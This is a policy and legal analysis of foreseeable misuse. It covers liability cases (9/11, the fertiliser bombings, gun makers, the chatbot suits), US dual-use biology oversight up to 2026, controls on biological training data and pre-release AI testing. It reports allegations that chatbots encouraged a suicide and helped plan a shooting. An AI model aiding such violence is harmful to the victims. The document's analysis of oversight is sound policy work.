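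Product liability is a rule-in standard because the passer-by carries the burden of proof. The bar is lower than it may sound, however. Under the civil standard, the passer-by must show it is more likely than not that a reasonable maker would have expected this kind of misuse, but the misuse itself can be quite improbable.

### A harm without precedent

Courts ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, and a harm can pass that test the first time it occurs. For example, in the Southern District of New York's *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), around seventy of the injured and representatives of the dead sued airlines, security companies, the owners of the World Trade Center and the aircraft maker Boeing. The airlines argued that terrorists had never before used a hijacked plane as a suicidal weapon to destroy buildings.

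Judge Alvin Hellerstein accepted that the plaintiffs' claim might be true and let the September 11 suits against the airlines continue. Airlines screened passengers because of the risk of hijacking, and a hijacked plane may crash. Deaths on the ground were therefore among the hazards that screening existed to prevent. The airlines did not have to foresee which buildings the planes would hit.

The claim against Boeing, that its cockpit doors were too easy to force open, was closer to an ordinary product case. Boeing replied that federal rules had not required impenetrable doors and that nobody could have foreseen the attacks. Hellerstein noted that terrorists had hijacked many planes and that others had blown themselves up to kill as many people as possible, although nobody had combined the two. He could not say that the risk of a crash was unforeseeable to an aircraft manufacturer. Unprecedented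 misuse of AI may also be just a new combination of known things. For example, people can know that poisoners exist and that a model gives good chemistry advice without having seen an AI-assisted poisoning.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a judge describes it. The September 11 attacks could be described as crashes after hijackings, which were familiar in 2001, or as suicide attacks on skyscrapers by airliner, which were not. New York courts limit this freedom by asking what hazard the precaution was meant to prevent. In *Di Ponzio v. Riordan* (1997), which Hellerstein discussed, petrol station attendants had failed to make a customer turn off his engine, and his car rolled backwards and hit someone. The court rejected the claim because the duty to have engines turned off exists to prevent fires and explosions, not rolling cars.

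Past events still count as evidence. Hellerstein compared Boeing's case with one from 1963 in which a six-year-old boy threw a railway switch and derailed a train. The railway had used that kind of switch for more than forty years and nobody had ever tampered with this one, so that court found the boy's act unforeseeable.

In 2003, Hellerstein was deciding whether to dismiss the suits before either side had gathered evidence, so he had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, and he did not find that anyone had been careless. He later set limits on the duty. In the Southern District of New York's *In re September 11 Litigation* (2009), he held that American Airlines and its security contractor had no duty over the damage to the second tower, which a United flight had hit. FindLaw's *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation* describes it as ironic that he relied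 on the unforeseeability of a second hijacking, after rejecting a similar argument from the airlines in 2003. JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) reports a third ruling, in which he rejected a claim over less direct damage, the loss of Tower 7, which fell after one of the main towers collapsed.

### Harms with many precedents

Although even an unprecedented attack can be foreseeable, courts in the suits over fertiliser bombs held that a familiar type of attack was not.

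In April 1995 a bomb made with ammonium nitrate fertiliser killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Survivors and relatives sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had made the fertiliser and sold an explosive grade of it labelled for farm use. As evidence that the industry knew of the danger, they alleged that a speaker at a trade symposium in the early 1970s had asked how big an explosion "maliciously minded people" could make with ordinary fertiliser, and had pointed out that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load into a town.

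Russell (1996) dismissed the suit in *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*. Under Oklahoma law, a later act relieves the manufacturer of liability if it is independent of the manufacturer's actions, sufficient by itself to cause the injury, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen the possibility of a terrorist bomb somewhere in the United States, but held that this possibility was not enough to make the bombing reasonably foreseeable. The typical buyer was a farmer, and the bombers had bought the fertiliser from a farm cooperative. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998. According to LexPlug's summary of that decision, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, the court also held that the fertiliser was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer.

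The owner of the World Trade Center could point to a stronger history of misuse when it sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing there. Protesters had bombed a University of Wisconsin building with ammonium nitrate in 1970. Britain and Ireland had restricted such fertilisers after terrorist bombings, and Peru had banned sales of two kinds in 1992. The owner also had an alternative design to cite, a process patented in 1968 that made ammonium nitrate non-detonable by adding 5% to 10% of another fertiliser. The process allegedly had a nominal cost, and anyone could use it free of charge from 1985.

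Roth (1999), in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, still upheld the suit's dismissal, because the products were harmless until the bombers mixed them with other chemicals, the makers had no control over them after the sale, and bombing was entirely foreign to the products' purpose. Roth also agreed with the trial judge that the earlier incidents made the attack no more than "a remote or theoretical possibility". Any knowledge the makers had of those incidents would show only that they subjectively foresaw the danger, but the test under New Jersey law is what a maker could reasonably have anticipated in light of the industry's general experience.

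A second fertiliser bomb in the United States was probably no less foreseeable than the attacks of September 11. Roth's opinion partly explains the result by quoting a New Jersey rule that "[f]airness, not foreseeability alone, is the test" of duty. The fertiliser makers sold a useful product to people they could not check. When Hellerstein distinguished these cases in 2003, he emphasised that the airlines controlled who and what came on board. William Hoeveler, concurring in *Arcadian*, was uneasy about the reasoning. He called lack of foreseeability a "slender and temporal reed" and left open whether further attacks and a failure to use available safeguards would eventually create a duty.

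Criminal misuse of guns was clearly foreseeable. In *Hamilton*, a jury found that 15 of 25 handgun makers had distributed their guns negligently. Three of them had to pay damages to Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot with a gun that was never found, and to his mother. Fox's damages were $3.95 million, but each of the three owed only a portion based on its share of the national market, which was about $241,000 for Beretta.

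New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, then held that the makers had owed no such duty. A long chain of distributors, shops, later buyers and sometimes thieves separated them from the shooting. The court also found no evidence that different marketing would have prevented Fox's injury, while the proposed changes would have eliminated many lawful sales. It left open a narrower duty, under which a maker might have to stop selling to particular distributors if it knows, or has reason to know, that they consistently supply traffickers.

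In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that a state statute barred a suit against Navegar, which made the semi-automatic pistols a gunman used to kill eight people in a San Francisco office building in 1993. The statute said that a gun was not defective merely because its dangers outweighed its benefits. California repealed the provision in 2002, but in 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse.

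| Case | Had similar misuse happened before? | What mainly decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaines-Tabb* (1996, 1998) | Yes | The bombers' crime was a superseding cause | Dismissed |
| *Arcadian* (1999) | Yes | The product was harmless until altered, and its makers couldn't control it after sale | Dismissed |
| *Hamilton* (2001) | Constantly | The link was remote, with no proof that the proposed precautions would have worked | No duty |
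| *Merrill* (2001) | Constantly | A state statute | The maker won |
| *September 11*, airlines (2003) | No | Airlines controlled boarding and screened to prevent hijackings | Allowed to continue |
| *September 11*, Boeing (2003) | No | A secure door would have guarded against the very intrusion that occurred | Allowed to continue |

Past misuse is a poor predictor of these results. Control over the dangerous thing and a precaution aimed at the danger are better predictors. A company that offers an AI model only through its own service keeps control of it, so its position is similar to that of the airlines. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and is more like a fertiliser maker. If the attacker first retrained the model to remove its safeguards, the developer could also argue that the attacker had substantially altered it.

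This would be an awkward result, because an irreversible release might carry less liability than a reversible one. A claimant could answer that the AI developer chose to give up control by publishing the weights, whereas fertiliser makers had little choice about losing control of what they sold. If publication was careless because the safeguards were easy to remove, section 449 would prevent the developer from using their removal as an excuse.

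### The suits over chatbots

These design rules apply to an AI model only if it counts as a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the *Restatement (Third)* covers "tangible personal property distributed commercially", which fits a nail gun better than a chatbot. The best-known ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled, and that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, a federal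 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

*Garcia* concerned harm to the chatbot's user, a boy who had a direct relationship with the company. The case involved no intervening criminal. The ruling supports the argument that a chatbot is a product, but it offers little guidance on liability when a user sets out to hurt someone else.

The suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 raise the question of foreseeable misuse. A woman whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the shooting. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Law360's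 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the latest reported step, her reply that the constitutional protection of free speech does not shield the company's conduct.

OpenAI's argument is stronger against the claim that it should have warned someone about this man than against the claim that the chatbot's design made it too willing to help plan violence. What the company knew about him is central to the first claim, just as the gun makers' knowledge of particular distributors would have been in *Hamilton*. For the design claim, it would be enough that a reasonable developer would expect some users to seek such help, even if the company didn't know about any one of them. The widow would still have to show that a better design would have changed what happened, which may be difficult if the gunman could have found the same information elsewhere.

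A survivor of the FSU shooting filed a separate federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026: *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida had already sued on 1 June, the first US state to do so. In September its attorney general requested an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models (Bonifacic, 2026: *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). That request needs a different kind of support from a claim for damages. Even if Florida proved all its allegations about ChatGPT's role in past attacks, it would not have shown that models still in development will be dangerous, or that a milder order would be inadequate.

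In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks and other harms. Criminal liability would make a developer's knowledge more important, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind.

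The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A claimant must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introductory text extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. These examples don't settle whether using an AI model to plan a murder counts. But under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim, so a user's crime would not automatically relieve the developer of a defective model of liability.

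### How the outcome changes the judgement

In all these suits, people who know about a disaster must decide what someone should have expected before it. Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested how well people do this. One group of participants, acting as if at an administrative hearing before any flood, decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood that would damage a riverside property. A second group received parallel evidence as if at a trial after the flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent.

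Twenty-four percent of the people judging in advance thought the flood was likely enough to justify the precaution, while 57% of those judging afterwards found the city negligent for not having taken it. The second group also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a third of people would condemn a decision they would have approved beforehand. Another group received instructions designed to counter the effect of hindsight, but its answers did not differ significantly from those of the second group.

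This was one scenario with mock jurors, and the size of the effect may well differ in a real trial. Judges also know about the danger of hindsight. Hellerstein warned against imposing liability with "the wisdom born of the event", and the judges in the fertiliser cases did not treat the harm as foreseeable just because it had happened. Still, the experiment gives regulators a reason to be careful when they use court decisions as examples of what is foreseeable, because the people who made those decisions already knew that the harm had occurred.

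Courts also see a biased sample. A foreseeable misuse that never happens injures no one, so it leads to no lawsuit. Someone who reads only court cases will find many warnings that came true and hardly any that didn't, and may conclude that foreseeable misuse usually occurs.

### Moving the test to before the harm

A finding that misuse is foreseeable is a weaker justification for a restriction than for damages. In a lawsuit, the harm has already happened and the court has to decide who pays for it. A restriction imposed before any misuse burdens people immediately, even though the harm may never happen. "Foreseeable" can describe a yearly chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and that difference can decide whether a restriction is justified.

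A court's refusal to impose liability is weak evidence against regulation. In *Arcadian*, Judge Roth expressly left any expansion of the manufacturers' duty to the legislature. Several governments had already restricted the same fertilisers because of attacks that the US courts considered too few and scattered to establish liability. These positions are compatible because a regulator can require all manufacturers to use a safer formula in future without deciding that any of them is liable for a past bombing.

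Liability also works badly for the largest harms, because no company can pay for them. After September 11, Congress capped the total liability of the airlines and several other defendants at the limits of their insurance and set up a public fund to compensate victims. A developer that expects similar treatment or bankruptcy has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. This is a reason to impose some restrictions in advance, but it does not show which catastrophes are likely enough to justify them.

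Besides proving foreseeability, the claimant in a design case usually has to name a specific alternative and show that it would have reduced the harm at a reasonable cost. This requirement may be the most useful part of the doctrine. The gun claimants in *Hamilton* lost partly because they couldn't meet it. Anyone who proposes to restrict an AI capability could face the same requirement. They could not then argue that any restriction on a model is justified because criminals will obviously misuse it. An output filter that works would also be easier to defend than a ban.

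### Whether liability discourages testing

An AI developer's own tests can be used as evidence against it, a problem that fertiliser makers had to a lesser degree. Suppose a company tests how much its model helps novices make a poison, finds a clear effect, and releases the model anyway. If someone later uses the model to poison people, the victims' lawyers can demand the test results, which will be strong evidence that the company foresaw the misuse. A rival that never ran the test has no such results to hand over. Fear of liability might therefore lead companies to learn less about their models, or to avoid writing down what they learn.

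Ignorance is usually a poor defence, because courts ask what the maker should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Similarly, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because it didn't look.

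This reply is convincing for well-known dangers. Once most leading developers test for help with biological weapons, a company that doesn't will have trouble explaining why. The reply is less convincing for a danger that only one company has thought of. A court might find that a reasonable developer would not have tested for it, which would leave the company that did worse off than its rivals. Outside testing reduces the problem, since a developer gains little by avoiding a test if a government institute will run it and publish the results.

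Test results can also help the defence. A company that found no effect, or found one and added a filter that passed further tests, can show the jury that it took care. The public most needs tests from companies that suspect the results will be bad and don't intend to act on them, but these companies also have the strongest incentive not to test.

New Jersey's rule in *Arcadian* would remove part of the penalty, because it treats what one manufacturer foresaw as irrelevant. But the rule also protects a company that knew its product was dangerous, as long as the rest of the industry did not. Under Section 448 of the *Restatement (Second)*, by contrast, a defendant who actually realised that it was creating an opportunity for crime cannot use the crime as an excuse.

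Legislators could avoid the choice by making tests compulsory, so that no company gains by staying ignorant. They could also limit how claimants use the results. US federal courts already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a claimant offers it to prove fault, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. That rule doesn't cover tests done before anyone was hurt. Extending it to all such tests would deprive victims of their best evidence against a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model. A narrower rule could protect results only if the developer gave them to a regulator before release and adopted the safeguards that the results showed were needed.

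## Reasonably anticipated misuse in dual-use research oversight

Before an experiment starts, biologists who study dangerous germs with US government funding must consider how others might misuse the results. This requirement resembles the compulsory tests that legislators could impose on AI developers. Learning why a virus spreads might help a team design a vaccine, but it might also help someone else make the virus spread faster. Policymakers call research "dual-use" when it has a legitimate purpose but its results could also do harm.

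### What the definition covers

Only some dual-use research worries governments enough to need special review. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, gives the definition the US government adopted in 2012. Dual-use research of concern is life-science research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, technologies or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". The threat must have broad potential consequences, for example to public health, farming, the environment or national security.

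"Reasonably anticipated" had no official meaning for years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the health department for using the phrase in a related framework without a standard for applying it. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set a standard. Relevant experts must generally expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", though they don't need high confidence. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy gives no percentage, so two experts who both put the chance at 3% could still disagree about whether the outcome qualifies.

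"Directly misapplied" excludes knowledge that would help an attacker only after a lot of further work. Without this limit, the definition would cover much of microbiology. The 2024 policy replaced the phrase with clearer wording, which refers to misuse that needs "no, or only minor, modification" of the results.

"Significant threat" refers to how much harm misuse would cause. The 2024 policy kept this phrase but no longer required the potential consequences to be broad.

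None of these phrases requires past misuse, or even an estimate of how likely misuse is, because "reasonably anticipated" applies to what the experiment will produce. The misuse itself only has to be something that "could" happen. Suppose an experiment has a 30% chance of producing a dangerous method, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody would use such a method if it existed. The yearly chance of misuse is then 0.03%, but a reviewer needs only the 30% to conclude that the result is reasonably anticipated.

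This standard requires less evidence than foreseeability in product liability, which applies to the misuse itself. It would be a weak basis for a ban, but for most of the time since 2012, meeting the definition led only to a review and a plan for reducing the risk.

### How a proposal goes through review

The first rules applied to a short list. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), from the White House science office, confined them to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The 2024 policy lengthened both lists and set out these steps:

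1. The lead scientist checks whether the project involves a listed agent and could be expected to have a listed effect, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or harder to treat.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution checks that answer and judges whether the project meets the definition.
3. If it does, the committee weighs the risks against the benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks, including how the team will communicate its results.
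4. The funding agency decides whether the potential benefits justify the potential risks. The experiments in question cannot start until it approves the plan.

Work that could produce an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential also had to go to a panel convened by the funder's parent department. If an ongoing project unexpectedly fell under the policy, the scientist had to stop work and report it.

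The lists make the first step easy, since most biologists can see at once that they don't work with a listed agent. But the lists can miss worrying research on other agents. In 2017 a Canadian team with commercial funding announced that it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents, so the US rules would not have required a review even if a federal agency had funded the work.

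### How the bar moved between 2004 and 2026

The US government initially favored openness. According to the National Academies, a 1985 presidential directive declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Concern about misuse grew after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published the Fink report, which recommended that scientists review certain "experiments of concern" before doing them. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

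| Date | Measure | What it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report | Seven kinds of experiment | A recommendation to review them |
| 2012 and 2014 | Policies for funders and for institutions | 15 agents, seven kinds of experiment | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Framework for enhanced pathogens | Work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Department-level review before funding |
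| May 2024 | Unified policy | More agents and effects, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Two levels of review |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Seven outcomes, with any infectious agent or toxin | Suspension of funding |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Seven outcomes, with any harmful biological agent | A funding ban, or independent review for less clear cases |

According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, the 2012 policy aimed both to reduce risks where appropriate and to collect the information needed for a better policy.

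The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the unified policy of 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent more dangerous in one of seven ways.

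The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the list of agents and distinguishes two groups of projects. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. If a project "could potentially" have such an outcome and consequences, an agency may fund it only after an independent body confirms that it doesn't belong in the banned group.

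This moves the burden of proof. Under the 2024 policy, a funder could accept a dangerous experiment because its benefits justified the risk. The new policy is close to a rule-out standard, since a project in the second group needs a review establishing that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Benefits still count to some extent, because under a footnote, reviewers must weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm. But whether a project is banned or reviewed depends on the term "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. It does define "has the potential", using the 2024 test of non-trivial likelihood almost word for word.

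The new system is not yet fully working. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, says that projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until it issues its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage allows 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the flagged research as paused. Congress could also write oversight into law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

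### The dispute over the bird flu papers

The main test of these ideas came before most of the rules existed. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wrote papers describing altered viruses that could spread between laboratory mammals. The NIH had helped fund both groups. The federal government had no dual-use policy yet, so it addressed the question of misuse only when the work was finished and *Science* and *Nature* were considering the papers.

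In December 2011 the government announced the biosecurity board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not put a probability on misuse, but it considered the possible harm unusually large. It had no power to stop publication, and the government passed the board's advice to the authors and editors as a request.

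Supporters of the restriction cited the death rate and noted that nobody can withdraw a published method. Opponents thought the evidence of danger was weaker than it looked. The virologist Peter Palese argued that many mild infections had probably gone uncounted, which would make the true death rate much lower. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, replied that blood surveys had found few such infections. Opponents also argued that the virus might evolve the same abilities in nature, and that health officials needed the details to recognise a dangerous strain in birds. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of flu experts and others favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

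The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Several things had changed since December:

- Fouchier had made it clearer that the altered virus was less deadly to the animals than some readers had understood.
- The board had heard more about how the findings could help officials to monitor outbreaks.
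- Nobody had found a workable way to give the full details only to people who needed them.
- Members had received a classified briefing.

In the threshold formula, the first change lowered L, the loss if someone misused the work. The second raised C, because withholding the papers would do more harm to public health. The third made the partial restriction the board had wanted impractical, leaving a choice between full publication and none. None of these changes is evidence about whether anyone intended to use the virus as a weapon. The classified briefing may have covered that, but outsiders cannot check.

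Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The government released its first dual-use policy on the day the meeting opened. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Patterson (2012) explained the policy to a council representing research universities, using H5N1 research as a case study. The policy addressed one obvious failure in the episode by having agencies check the research they fund for dual-use risks, rather than wait for a finished paper.

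### Whether reviewers get it right

The 12–6 vote shows that well-informed people can read the same papers, hear the same briefing and disagree, but not how often this happens. A good test would be to give the same proposals to several committees and count how often they reached the same classification. There appears to be no large published study of this kind for dual-use research.

The closest evidence on how consistently reviewers would judge dual-use research comes from ordinary grant review. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that the NIH had already funded, and found essentially no agreement between reviewers who rated the same application. They were judging scientific quality, which may be harder to agree on than whether a virus is on a list. But the last step of dual-use review, judging whether a result would pose a significant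 threat, seems at least as open to dispute as scientific quality.

The evidence that officials restrict too much research is stronger. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The NIH first stopped 21 projects, then let ten of them resume. The 2025 pause looks similar. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news article, it stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its main list of agents. It seems more likely that the pause was too broad than that the policy was too lenient, because some of the other paused projects were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen.

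Missed cases are harder to count. The Government Accountability Office reported that the health department had reviewed only three projects under the 2017 framework. Such work may be rare, or scientists and funders may not have been referring it. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, written before the 2024 policy, found "substantial gaps" in US oversight.

Scientists have a reason to answer "no" when they assess their own projects, because a "yes" means delay and paperwork. But under the 2026 policy, a researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also lets the independent body check a random sample of up to 25% of "no" answers each year, which could give the first decent estimate of how many cases the system misses. For example, if auditors checked 1,000 answers and disagreed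 with 20, the error rate among the "no" answers would be about 2%, assuming the auditors were right.

Critics expect the new policy to damage public-health work. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that a microbiologists' society warned it could hinder the response to outbreaks. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, quoted in the 虎嗅网 article, says the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but he told the same reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. The government disagrees with the critics. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces subjective rules, and says it does not prohibit the development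 of essential medical products. Most of this is prediction because the agencies have not yet issued their guidance, but some of the paused projects have already lost more than a year.

It is even harder to tell whether oversight has prevented anything. No attack is known to have used the H5N1 papers in the 14 years since the board's second vote, but this is weak evidence that publication was harmless. If publication had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, there would still have been an 87% chance of seeing none so far. Nor would anyone find out if a committee had prevented an attack by persuading a team to drop an experiment that a terrorist would have copied. Officials can measure delays, wrongly stopped projects and disagreements between committees, but these are mostly burdens and errors of oversight. Even an absence of disagreements and missed dangers would not show that a regime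 was well judged, because stopping all research would achieve the same result.

### Applying the same rules to AI

Reviewing AI models the way institutions review experiments would be difficult from the first step, which is checking whether the work involves a listed agent. A laboratory knows which virus it is working with, but a general-purpose model can discuss every virus in the literature, as well as software flaws and forged documents. A list of agents would therefore cover either every such model or none.

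A list of effects transfers to AI better than a list of agents. In 2013, when the science office invited comments on its draft rules, one respondent suggested dropping the agents and reviewing any research with one of the seven listed effects. The office kept its list of agents, but the 2026 policy is almost exactly what that respondent proposed. A similar list for AI might include helping a novice to make a pathogen more transmissible. AI developers define their own biology thresholds in broadly this way. The drawback is vagueness, which scientists also dislike in the 2026 policy.

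The second problem is that US dual-use policy works mainly through conditions on grants, and a company that trains models with its investors' money may have no grant to lose. The government says in the 2026 policy that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at all US entities would take further legislation. The same gap affects screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone would normally need to turn a computer's design into an organism. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls on Congress to extend screening to everyone else.

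Even for grant holders, the rules largely exclude AI models. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. The 2026 policy bans purely computational research only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Otherwise, it applies only once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology. Waiting for the laboratory stage makes some sense because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. This reasoning is weaker if the developer publishes the model's weights, because the person who later builds the agent may be in a laboratory that no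 US funder oversees.

Timing is a third difficulty. A biologist who applies for a grant can usually say what the experiment is meant to produce. Developers train a general-purpose model to get better at many things, and often find out what it can do only by testing it after training, for instance in trials that measure how much it helps novices with laboratory work. A review of the plans before training would therefore miss many of the model's abilities. The biology rules offer a partial remedy because they also apply while work is under way. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. A developer could follow a similar rule when a test reveals an unexpected ability, if it has not yet published the weights.

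AI is easier to handle than the bird flu papers in one respect. The biosecurity board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all, but a company that keeps its model's weights private can limit access to vetted users.

### Controls on biological training data

Developers have applied the idea of a list most directly to models trained on biological data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on the genomes of a vast range of organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and reported that the model did poorly on those viruses as a result. This exclusion resembles the list of 15 agents, but it applies before training, so nobody has to predict exactly which abilities the model will develop. It also makes the model less useful to researchers studying human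 viruses.

Because Evo 2's weights are public, other people can train it on the data that was left out. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues did so under controlled conditions and found that further training restored a limited part of the model's predictive ability on human viruses. Predicting a virus's properties is far from making one, but the result suggests that leaving data out is more likely to slow a skilled user than to stop one.

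A similar method exists for language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models knew much less about the subject, kept their general abilities, and resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so the method offers less protection when a user can look the material up.

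In early 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments control access to some biological data. Their "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels, would leave most data open and restrict the small part most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities, such as new measurements that link changes in a pathogen's genes to how it spreads or evades immunity. Nobody can recall sequences that have been public for years, so the scheme is most useful for data that scientists have yet to produce.

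Like the evidence behind dual-use policy in general, the evidence for such controls concerns potential harm. It covers what a model could do with pathogen data and includes no case of anyone using a model trained on that data to cause an outbreak. But data controls would partly solve the problem of overseeing private AI companies that receive no public money. Public agencies fund much of the research that produces pathogen data, so they could make controlled access a condition of biologists' grants. A company that wanted to train on the data would then have to accept the access terms. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could still publish similar data without restriction.

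## What tests before release can show

Restricting a model or its training data is worthwhile only if the model would help someone cause harm. Before release, the evidence on that question comes almost entirely from tests, and most tests cover a small part of the route from a capability to a victim. A model can answer hard questions about viruses without putting anyone in danger. For harm to follow, five things must be true:

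1. The model can do the task, or an important part of it.
2. It helps a real person to do the task.
3. That help exceeds what the person could get from existing tools.
4. Someone with access to the model wants to cause the harm.
5. Other obstacles, such as obtaining materials or avoiding the police, do not stop them.

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) grade evidence about misuse in three stages. Plausibility is whether anyone could use a system for a particular harm. Performance is how well the system serves that purpose, including its cost and reliability. Observed use is whether people actually use the system that way.

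| Method | What testers do | What it can establish | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model | The model can do the task at least once | Plausibility |
| Benchmark | Testers score the model on a fixed set of questions | How well the model does such tasks by itself | Performance |
| Uplift study | Researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools | The model helps people, and by more than existing tools do | Performance |
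| Expert forecast | Researchers ask informed people how likely the harm is | Nothing directly, but it gives an estimate of attackers' intentions and obstacles | A substitute for observed use |

No test of an unreleased model can provide evidence of how people use it in the real world. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers for these tests, because they would have to give them access to the model.

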